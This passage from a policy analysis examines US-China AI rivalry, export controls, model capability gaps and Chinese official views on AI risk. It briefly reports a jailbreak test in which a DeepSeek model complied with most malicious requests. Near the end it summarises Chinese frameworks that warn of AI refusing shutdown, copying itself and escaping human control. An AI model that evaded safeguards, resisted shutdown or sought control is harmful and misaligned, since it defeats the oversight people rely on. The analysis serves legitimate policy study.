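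The stock market adds to the pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, and a month earlier Amodei had predicted something equivalent within one to two years. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments on Chinese policy, the independent writer Johanna Costigan observes that markets move on such remarks. If so, a believable promise of slower progress would also move them, probably down. A cap on training would leave companies with data centers built for models they could no longer train, though they could still use the data centers to run existing models.

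American companies also use the race to get what they want from the government. They invoke China when they argue for more data centers and lighter regulation, and OpenAI has called AI a race that the United States "can and must win." *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, published by The Wire China in September 2025, calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and reproduces part of a letter from OpenAI to the White House. Paraná (2026) makes a similar case in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine. Beijing has an obvious interest in this criticism, but Paraná admits that the rivalry is real. He argues that talk of a race can help create one, because once each side assumes that the other will exploit any restraint, speeding up looks rational to both.

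People cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, argues that export controls push the Chinese to build their own. It is hard to say how much the US would slow down if China stopped. The government would lose its best argument for speed, but American companies would still be competing with one another.

### What pulls the other way in Washington

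The administration fears some of the models it wants American companies to build. CSIS finds that both governments face this conflict. Each needs the best commercial models to compete but worries that those models could create security threats it can't manage. By May 2026, neither had fully worked out how to handle this at home, let alone what to propose in negotiations. Trump has said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development.

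Elections can also push in this direction. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, wrote before the September 2026 summit that Trump was courting China over AI to help Republicans keep their slim majorities in Congress that November. Asia Times reports that he expected little more than "toothless risk management clauses", then a return to containment after the vote. This is a cynical reading, but if Chen is right, American politicians can gain from appearing careful about AI, at least temporarily.

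Some Americans want to redirect the race. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who meets Chinese counterparts, and the legal writer Kevin Frazier want the United States to put more effort into practical applications of AI, as China does. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the United States is pursuing the wrong goal. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are heading in different directions but argues that the comparison hides weaknesses in both strategies. A country that shifted its effort toward applications would not necessarily slow down. It might spend less on the largest training runs and spread AI through its economy faster.

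According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), electricity is the biggest bottleneck in American companies' AI buildout, and the research firm BloombergNEF expects China to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. Yet Washington has treated this constraint as a reason to hurry. Its Action Plan uses the comparison with China's grid to argue for building faster.

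### What Beijing wants from AI

China's State Council, or cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" program in August 2025 with *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which directs ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for more than 70% of the relevant users to adopt new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. VandeHei describes the second target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy. That overstates it, because a country could reach 90% with smartphones and shopping assistants while many of its factories ran much as before.

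China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, covers the years to 2030 and makes AI central to the whole economy. In a piece for the DigiChina collection, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Officials expect AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan (about $1.47 trillion), according to China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan*.

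Much of China's urgency comes from trouble at home. In the opening chapter of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, the planners admit that demand is sluggish, that jobs and incomes are under pressure, and that a changing population is creating new problems. VandeHei reports that China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, that its over-60s nearly equal the entire US population in number, and that youth unemployment is 19%. The planners want robots to do dangerous or understaffed work, AI to help care for the old, and new intelligent products to get people spending.

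These aims can conflict. A robot that replaces a missing worker in one province may take a young person's job in another. The State Council therefore tells officials to steer innovation toward fields that create jobs and to use AI to assess the risks to employment. Beijing wants AI because it is concerned about stability, but if layoffs spread, the same concern could lead it to slow the technology's use, though it would have much less reason to slow the training of new models.

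China's history also gives it a reason to move fast. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September 2026 that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again" (*What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit*, 2026). He admitted he was guessing at China's motives. But if he is right, Beijing would see a proposal for a general slowdown as a request to stay behind, even from a partner that sincerely feared AI.

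### Self-reliance, local rivalry and free models

According to Paul Triolo, who has written for DigiChina, China's new Five-Year Plan puts far more weight on doing without American technology than the previous plan, which was written before the American chip controls of 2022. Chinese planners want domestic chips, software, data and applications that work together, so that no foreign government can cut off an essential part.

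Companies have a financial incentive to go along. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, describes in the same collection a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. Some data centers that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon even before the plan was final, because public contracts in practice require it. American restrictions strengthen this effort, and Chinese progress then strengthens the American case for restrictions. Paraná compares this spiral to an arms race between states that each want only to be safe.

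China's local governments also compete with one another. In the last few years they rushed to build data centers to meet regional targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or whether anyone needed them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the new plan as an attempt by the central government to take back control and get more out of scarce chips. By one state-backed measure, China has reached only about 28% of its potential cloud use, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, because so many Chinese organizations still run their own small data centers. Beijing's plan would reduce waste and might also give inspectors fewer, larger sites to watch. But its struggle to stop cities from building unneeded data centers suggests that it could also have trouble stopping them from building ones that an agreement forbids.

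Giving AI models away helps China both commercially and diplomatically. Sun argues that when chips are scarce, it makes sense for a company like DeepSeek to publish its model and compete on efficiency. This practice has won Chinese models many users abroad, and VandeHei reports that five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, come from Chinese firms. Users who build on Chinese models may also come to prefer Chinese standards and services.

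In July 2026 China followed up this appeal by launching the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. None of its 29 founding members is a major Western democracy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that Xi presented it as a milestone and again promoted open-source AI as a public good. Yet Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of its most advanced models at the same time, though the heads of Chinese labs said nobody had pressed them to close their models. If China did restrict its best models, a deal on frontier models would become easier to enforce, because governments cannot recall weights once they are published.

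### China's military motives

China's Five-Year Plan promises to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of ways to counter them. It also calls for making it easier for the armed forces to adopt advanced civilian technology. American officials call this civil-military fusion, and it makes them reluctant to accept any Chinese AI project as purely commercial. The United States also blurs the line between commercial and military AI, since the Action Plan urges the Pentagon to adopt AI that private companies develop.

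China's generals have also been able to study the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on February 28, 2026. American commanders credited cyber and space operations with opening the way for their aircraft. CSIS expects Beijing to conclude that data centers and satellites are important targets in this and future conflicts. During the war, Chinese-linked firms reportedly sold intelligence on the movements of American forces, which they produced using AI and public information.

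Little of this requires superintelligence. Drone swarms, faster analysis of satellite images and better planning depend on AI that is reliable, cheap and built into equipment. The Chinese and American armed forces could both still make much of this progress under a treaty that limited only the largest training runs. That would make such a treaty easier for generals to accept, but would leave many of the risks of military escalation in place.

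### Is Beijing racing toward superintelligence?

Most specialists think the Chinese leadership mainly wants AI to be widely used. Kyle Chan told Congress that the leadership's goal is not AGI, and in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) he finds it puzzling that two governments that agree on AI's importance differ so much over AGI. Sheehan says that AI is by far the technology Beijing cares about most, and that Xi thinks it can improve a huge number of industries. In the United States, by contrast, people judge each new result by whether it brings AGI closer.

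American Affairs suggests that Beijing has made a sincere and possibly correct judgment about where AI's benefits will appear, rather than settling for second best because it lacks chips, as some think. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, is more skeptical. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, she sees a good deal of hype and no guarantee that the bet will succeed.

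Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese labs take AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, more seriously than most people believe. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors showed that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is devoted to building AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes programs in the city that expose AI to real-world problems as a way of reaching general AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute over how seriously China takes AGI as a debate between a believer and a skeptic. The skeptic makes the stronger case, especially on government policy.

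Each kind of evidence has something for both sides:

| Evidence | For wide use | For a race to AGI or beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' texts | The government's 2026 work report, a one-year program, does not mention AGI, as DigiChina notes | In the Five-Year Plan, leaders promise to explore "pathways towards general AI" and to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" |
| State funding | ChinaTalk finds no central AGI project; "AI Plus" supports pilot sites and industrial uses | Officials will study building "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters; CSET describes AGI programs in Wuhan |
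| Company aims | Brookings describes agents in phones, robotaxis and plans for humanoid robots by the thousands | DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, Chorzempa told Thompson |
| Compute spending | The United States invests far more in AI | Chinese firms cannot get all the chips they want, so low spending may not mean low ambition |

The leaders' texts are the best guide to what officials get rewarded for, and they point fairly clearly to wide use of AI. Costigan notes that the Chinese term in the five-year plan translates as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind equal to a person's. She reads the wording as prudent, since Beijing encourages researchers to explore human-level AI without staking the country's future on it. But the plan is public, and a government with a secret program would be very unlikely to announce it there.

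Low Chinese spending is weaker evidence of low ambition than it looks, because Chinese companies can't buy as much as they would like. It does show that no Chinese company can currently match the largest American projects, however much it wants to. Investment totals can also miss other forms of help, such as the cheap electricity that Sun describes.

Company aims have changed the most. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." From such statements, jacquesthibs gets the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. This is one observer's reading, and founders in both countries have reason to sound ambitious when talking to investors. But it fits the rest of the evidence. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, and the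 government lets them try while judging AI mostly by what it does for the economy.

Even if the two countries share a goal, they may pursue it differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level intelligence to come from machines that act in the physical world, while Silicon Valley expects it to come from software that improves itself, perhaps very suddenly. Each side's vision matches what it already has, which is factories and robots in China and chips in the United States. Qian warns that this makes it hard for either side to recognize what the other is building.

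### What different aims would mean for a deal

If a cap on frontier training would hurt China less than the United States, the two have room to bargain. Suppose the cap makes the Americans lose 6 points of advantage and the Chinese 2, and each side gains 5 because the shared danger falls. China then comes out 3 ahead and the United States 1 behind, so Washington refuses, even though the two together would gain 2. If China added a concession that was worth 2 to the Americans and set China back 2, each side would come out 1 ahead. For example, China might crack down on firms that copy American models, or admit more inspectors than it demanded in return.

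China expects concessions too. Chen says it really cares about access to technology and looser export controls, and he expects the United States to refuse both. American officials would think China was asking for a reward while giving up little, while Chinese officials would object to making concessions to a country that wants to freeze the race while it is ahead. The two governments' different aims leave room for a trade, but they would still have to agree on who should compensate whom.

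The numbers also depend on the assumption that both governments see the same danger. A government that thinks of AGI as a powerful industrial tool has less reason to cheat on a deal, because it has less to fear from losing the race, but it also has less reason to sign one, because it has less to fear from an uncontrollable system. The effect on a deal depends on whether the government discounts the value of winning more than the risk of disaster.

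Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that leave the hard problems of safety and security to the Americans and expect to build on the results. If only the American labs slowed down, the Chinese labs would have less to copy, but they would also have time to catch up. VandeHei puts the American lead at about half a year, so even a short pause could erase most of it. Chinese labs could then move ahead without having done the safety research they had relied on the Americans to do.

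A cap could also miss the Chinese route to AGI. If Qian is right about the role of robots and factories, limits on the largest training runs would constrain the American approach more than the Chinese one. The *Two Loops* paper makes this point about export controls, but it applies equally to a treaty. American negotiators might therefore ask for limits on "AI Plus" itself. Beijing could hardly accept them, because the program is its answer to a shrinking workforce and weak demand. It would be more promising to limit what a system can do, wherever it learned to do it, although inspectors would find capabilities harder to check than the number of chips.

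Finally, a government's aims can change faster than its treaties. The computing clusters that Chinese officials want to study could run services for millions of factories or train a frontier model, and nobody could tell which from a building permit. If a Chinese company showed that self-improving AI worked, a government that had treated AGI as a distant possibility might immediately want it. An agreement that relied on China's current lack of interest would then fail, so American negotiators would need limits they could check even if they were sure China did not want to cross them.

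## Does the American lead in chips help or hinder a deal?

American companies design the best AI chips, and Washington decides whether Chinese companies may buy them. Supporters of export controls think the controls give the United States time to develop AI carefully and something to offer China in return for restraint. Critics think they convince Beijing that every proposed limit is meant to hold China back. The American lead in chips is enormous, but so far it has put American models only a few months ahead of Chinese ones.

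### How far behind are Chinese models?

One measure of the gap is how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates this with an index of overall capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests in five fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, but the open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese.

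Other estimates give the performance gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) uses a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relies on analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, gives a third figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

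| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023, on one index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three simulated networks | About 4 months between release dates |
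| Caixin Global, April 2026 | Top models' performance | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Top models' performance | 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top models' performance | About 3% |

Chinese models can score a few percent lower than American ones and still be months behind. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly scores only about 3% higher than one that answers 94%, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. A small gap in scores is therefore poor evidence that China has caught up.

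Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the method. Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in May, and a Chinese model scores 145 in September. China is eight months behind if we compare its model with the January one, and four months behind if we use the May one. The blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the American scores, which gives six months (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

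The choice of test matters more. In July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence cited the Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as a sign that China was closing in. The same month, CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to match an American model on one index but trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another. Developers also choose which results to publish. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's private tests rated DeepSeek V4 Pro lower than DeepSeek's own report did.

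Distillation may explain some of this unevenness. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects it with Kimi K3's weak hacking results. A distilled model can learn only from what the original model produces, so it learns little about hacking from an American model that refuses to write attack code. The practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found developers using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A Chinese model may therefore be four months behind and still depend on the models ahead of it.

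Public comparisons, including CAISI's chart, also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026, and Chinese companies may be holding models back too. The best estimate of the gap between released models is roughly four to eight months, but the gap between the best models inside the laboratories could be larger.

### How far behind are Chinese chips?

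The gap in chips is much wider, though the estimates are rougher. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia, the leading American AI chip designer, and Huawei, its main Chinese rival. The analysis projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow in that time. If it grew by half while Nvidia's tripled, it would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%.

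Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that American designs were probably produced in 100 times the quantity. Together, these figures would put Chinese output at about 0.25% of American output. Five months later, his employer, Anthropic, published a figure of 4%. The two estimates cover different years and companies, but a sixteenfold difference suggests that nobody outside China knows the number well.

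Neither figure measures how much compute Chinese companies can use, because they also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. Anthropic cites a study that forecasts American compute at about 11 times that of China's AI sector, or 92% of the two countries' combined total, if Washington tightens its controls, as Anthropic wants.

### Controls, licenses and loopholes

The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It revised the controls a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

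In September 2025 the department extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended that rule for a year from November 10. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by having officials review license applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China to half of those to American customers and require buyers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

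Few restrictions applied to renting chips, so a Chinese company could train its models on American chips in Malaysia without importing any. Anthropic's paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licenses to obtain chips. Chinese companies could still rent chips from other owners.

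A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, largely closes this gap. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sellers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 760 H200s would take more than 10 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling.

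The evidence of smuggling is good, but no reliable total exists. Anthropic's paper reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese firms, of sending Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 Bessent complained that the department had been late to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

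### The argument for a wide lead

Anthropic's paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls, stops distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, Washington does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, including in its armed forces and hacking units, and sells cheap AI services to much of the world from Huawei and Alibaba data centers.

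Anthropic argues that an American lead would be better for safety, because when rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese companies would take enough care if they led. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

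A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. If American labs worked at half speed while Chinese labs continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. An 18-month lead, the middle of Anthropic's range, would last three years.

The paper also says a lead would give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade, and that safety talks are most likely to succeed when that lead is large. That leverage would come from chips because, as Chhabra testified, China has plenty of electricity and talent and seriously lags only in compute. He called chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in the contest, and therefore opposed selling H200s to China.

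Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors and in having Washington promote American AI abroad. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but the argument has two gaps. A lead gives more time for safety only if American companies slow down, and they compete with one another as well as with China. The leverage is also hard to use, because Washington would have to offer to relax the controls to get something in return, which would shrink the lead they protect. In the paper's good scenario the lead keeps growing, and Anthropic doesn't say there what would justify giving up part of it.

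### The argument that controls backfire

Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, argues the opposite. According to CSIS's summary, he says export controls shut American companies out of a huge market and speed up China's drive to make its own chips. Nvidia would profit from sales to China, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If China eventually makes enough good chips, Washington will no longer be able to use access to American ones as leverage in a deal. It also won't be able to cut off China's supply or easily count its chips.

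The political part of the argument is that export controls create distrust, which makes any agreement on AI harder to reach. Chinese officials have spent four years fighting a policy designed to limit China's AI, and may reasonably suspect that a treaty limiting AI has the same purpose. Their public statements are consistent with that suspicion. After the November rule, the commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But the ministry would probably have protested whatever it believed, so the statement alone does not show that controls changed anyone's mind.

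Anthropic replies that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Beijing had launched its Made in China 2025 plan and a national chip investment fund years earlier. China still can't buy extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines, and it struggles to make enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. This is a good answer to the claim that controls created China's chip program, but a weaker one to the claim that they strengthened it, because Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei, even when its chips are worse.

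### What China did when it could have asked for chips

Beijing had a good opportunity to seek relief from the chip controls in the first half of 2026, but it does not seem to have wanted it badly. Washington had agreed to sell H200s and reportedly issued licenses to some Chinese firms. But according to CSIS, none had reportedly reached China by late May, because the Communist Party restricted purchases. Huang joined the American delegation at the last minute when Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip export controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency as it became more self-sufficient.

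Washington can't trade chips for restraint when Beijing refuses to accept the chips. The refusal also undermines Huang's hope that sales would slow China's chip industry, since Beijing apparently prevented them from having that effect.

The refusal is weaker evidence about whether China wants compute in general, because the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, it came with conditions, and Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying controlled American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. The columnist Chen Xia still expected Beijing to want looser controls before the September summit. Chinese companies and the Chinese state may want different things, and the state would be the one negotiating a treaty.

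The November rule is a harder test because it threatens the supply that Chinese companies use. Moonshot expects that losing all access to computing abroad would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to at least 12, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If so, China has more to gain from an easing of the restrictions now than it did in May.

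So far Beijing has not broken off contact over the controls. The May summit revived the official AI dialogue, and the September summit produced an agreement on a channel for AI risks, while the main controls remained in force. In October Washington punished Chinese companies for alleged theft of trade secrets and told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington reverse both measures but also urged it to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November the ministry threatened countermeasures and again asked for consultation. But there is no sign that the controls have led China to accept any limit on its own AI.

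Washington has hardly tried to trade chips for Chinese restraint on AI. The conditions on H200 sales apply to sellers and buyers, and don't require the Chinese government to do anything on AI safety. The administration has instead limited its pressure on China to protect the trade relationship. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration paused planned sanctions over a vast Chinese hacking campaign, partly because officials feared for the trade deal. Beijing also has leverage. Chhabra warned that China wants America's most advanced technology in exchange for rare-earth and magnet licenses. An offer of chips for AI restraint would have to compete with everything else the two governments want from each other.

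### Is a deal easier with a clear leader?

Cheating by the country that is behind is less dangerous when the lead is wide. Suppose both countries stop training models, and China then resumes in secret for a year before inspectors find out. If it began 18 months behind, it would still be six months behind, but if it began only seven months behind, it would be five months ahead. Washington could therefore accept weaker inspections if it had a longer lead.

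A wide American lead makes a treaty easier for Washington to sign but harder for Beijing, which has more to fear from American cheating. If the Americans began 18 months ahead and trained in secret for a year while China paused, they would end up 30 months ahead. China would therefore need stricter inspections or some compensation for stopping. Roussel and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their model, where the leader joins a pause readily and the laggard holds out.

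Near-parity makes the risks more equal, but either side could then win by cheating briefly. The two sides would also have to decide what should be equal, because they are close in models but far apart in compute. Suppose the United States has 11 units of compute and China has one. A cap of two units each would make the United States give up 82% of its compute and let China double its own. A freeze at present levels would keep the ratio at 11 to 1. Neither government would accept the other's preferred version. They might agree on something in between, with Washington selling China chips up to China's limit. Those chips would also be easier for inspectors to track.

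Whether the lead is growing or shrinking may matter more than its size, because governments have a reason to wait if they expect to gain ground and to settle if they expect to lose it. If the November rule works, Beijing will have more reason to negotiate in 2027, but Washington will have less. If China's chip industry catches up, Washington will have more reason to negotiate and Beijing less. The best time for a trade would be when both governments think delay could hurt them, which requires Washington to doubt that its lead will last while China still needs the chips.

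## Do Chinese officials take the gravest AI risks seriously?

China is more likely to accept limits on AI, and to ask for less in return, if its leaders fear the technology itself. They increasingly say they do. Since 2024, official texts have moved from a vague line about AI safety to detailed warnings about systems that improve themselves and refuse to shut down. But the binding rules for Chinese companies still deal mainly with political content and social harm. Beijing seems worried enough to plan for an AI catastrophe but has so far given up little to prevent one.

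### Cheap and costly evidence

A speech about catastrophe is weak evidence of concern, because a government that isn't worried might give one to look responsible. A planning document is slightly stronger evidence, because officials have to agree on it and others may hold them to it. A binding rule is stronger still, because it burdens companies that the government wants to succeed. Enforcement and spending are the hardest to fake, because they mean delaying a product or paying for something.

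Suppose an American negotiator thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously. If a worried government would give a speech about it 90% of the time and an unworried one 60% of the time, hearing the speech would raise the estimate only to 60%. Suppose instead that a worried government has a 40% chance of blocking a dangerous model in a given year, and an unworried one a 5% chance. Seeing a model blocked would raise the estimate from 50% to 89%. A year without a block would lower it only to 39%, because even a worried government would probably not have blocked a model in that time.

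Actions that require a sacrifice can mislead too, since a government may have another reason for taking them. For example, a country that bans exports of hacking software protects people abroad, but it also keeps a weapon for itself.

### A word with two meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an article for an American think tank, points out that this blurs the distinctions between model safety, public safety and regime security.

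China's newest official account of AI's dangers is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by TC260, the national committee that sets the country's cybersecurity standards. The *anquan* risks it lists include a model that refuses to shut down, a model that produces illegal content, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. An American official who agreed with Beijing to "strengthen AI *anquan*" might be agreeing to address any of these.

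"Control" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Chinese officials may use it to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind when he says that humans must keep it. The most useful evidence is therefore a text that describes AI acting on its own against people's wishes, whatever the danger is called.

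### What the leaders have said

The main official texts differ a great deal in authority and subject:

| Text | Who issued it | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 | Party Central Committee | Officials | AI *anquan* in general |
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | Central Committee and State Council | Officials | AI as one of many hazards |
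| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi and the Politburo | Nobody formally, but officials follow it | AI's benefits and risks in general |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Two bodies under the cyberspace regulator | Nobody | Content, jobs, weapons and loss of control |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | National legislature | Everyone, but with no new duties on AI | Support for AI, ethics and oversight |
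| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Cyberspace regulator and other agencies | Developers, as guidance | Security and misbehaving agents |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260 | Nobody | As in 2.0, plus AI that improves itself |

The resolution adopted at the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee, mentions AI in several places, mostly as an industry to develop and manage. Only one clause deals with AI *anquan*. It calls for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, in the same sentence as stronger cybersecurity, and does not specify which dangers it means. At the Politburo session the following April, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Nearly a year and a half later, Framework 3.0 repeats that list almost word for word as something China should still be building.

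Xi became more specific in 2026. In January he warned the Politburo about loss of control while discussing future technologies in general. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he applied the term to AI itself, and Arcesati knows of no earlier case. She still doubts that Chinese leaders share Western safety researchers' fear of a model with goals of its own. One sign that they might is that Xi distinguishes "inherent" risks, which come from flaws in the technology, from "secondary" ones, which come from its effects on society.

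In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, says that Chinese leaders used to mention safety last in their remarks on AI, if at all. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of frontier models as distant. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful" change. She leaves open whether the leaders are sincere or are courting foreign opinion.

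In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI pursuing aims that people never wanted and endanger humanity's existence, according to jacquesthibs. Matt Sheehan says no outlet with this much authority has used stronger language about existential risk. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down. But the journal tells party officials what they may safely think, and officials who raise the subject can now cite a text like this, which they could not do a few years ago.

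### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. The first version was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and others, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which reproduces the official English text.

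The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the first version did not rule out AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. A year later, the drafters added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and they made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

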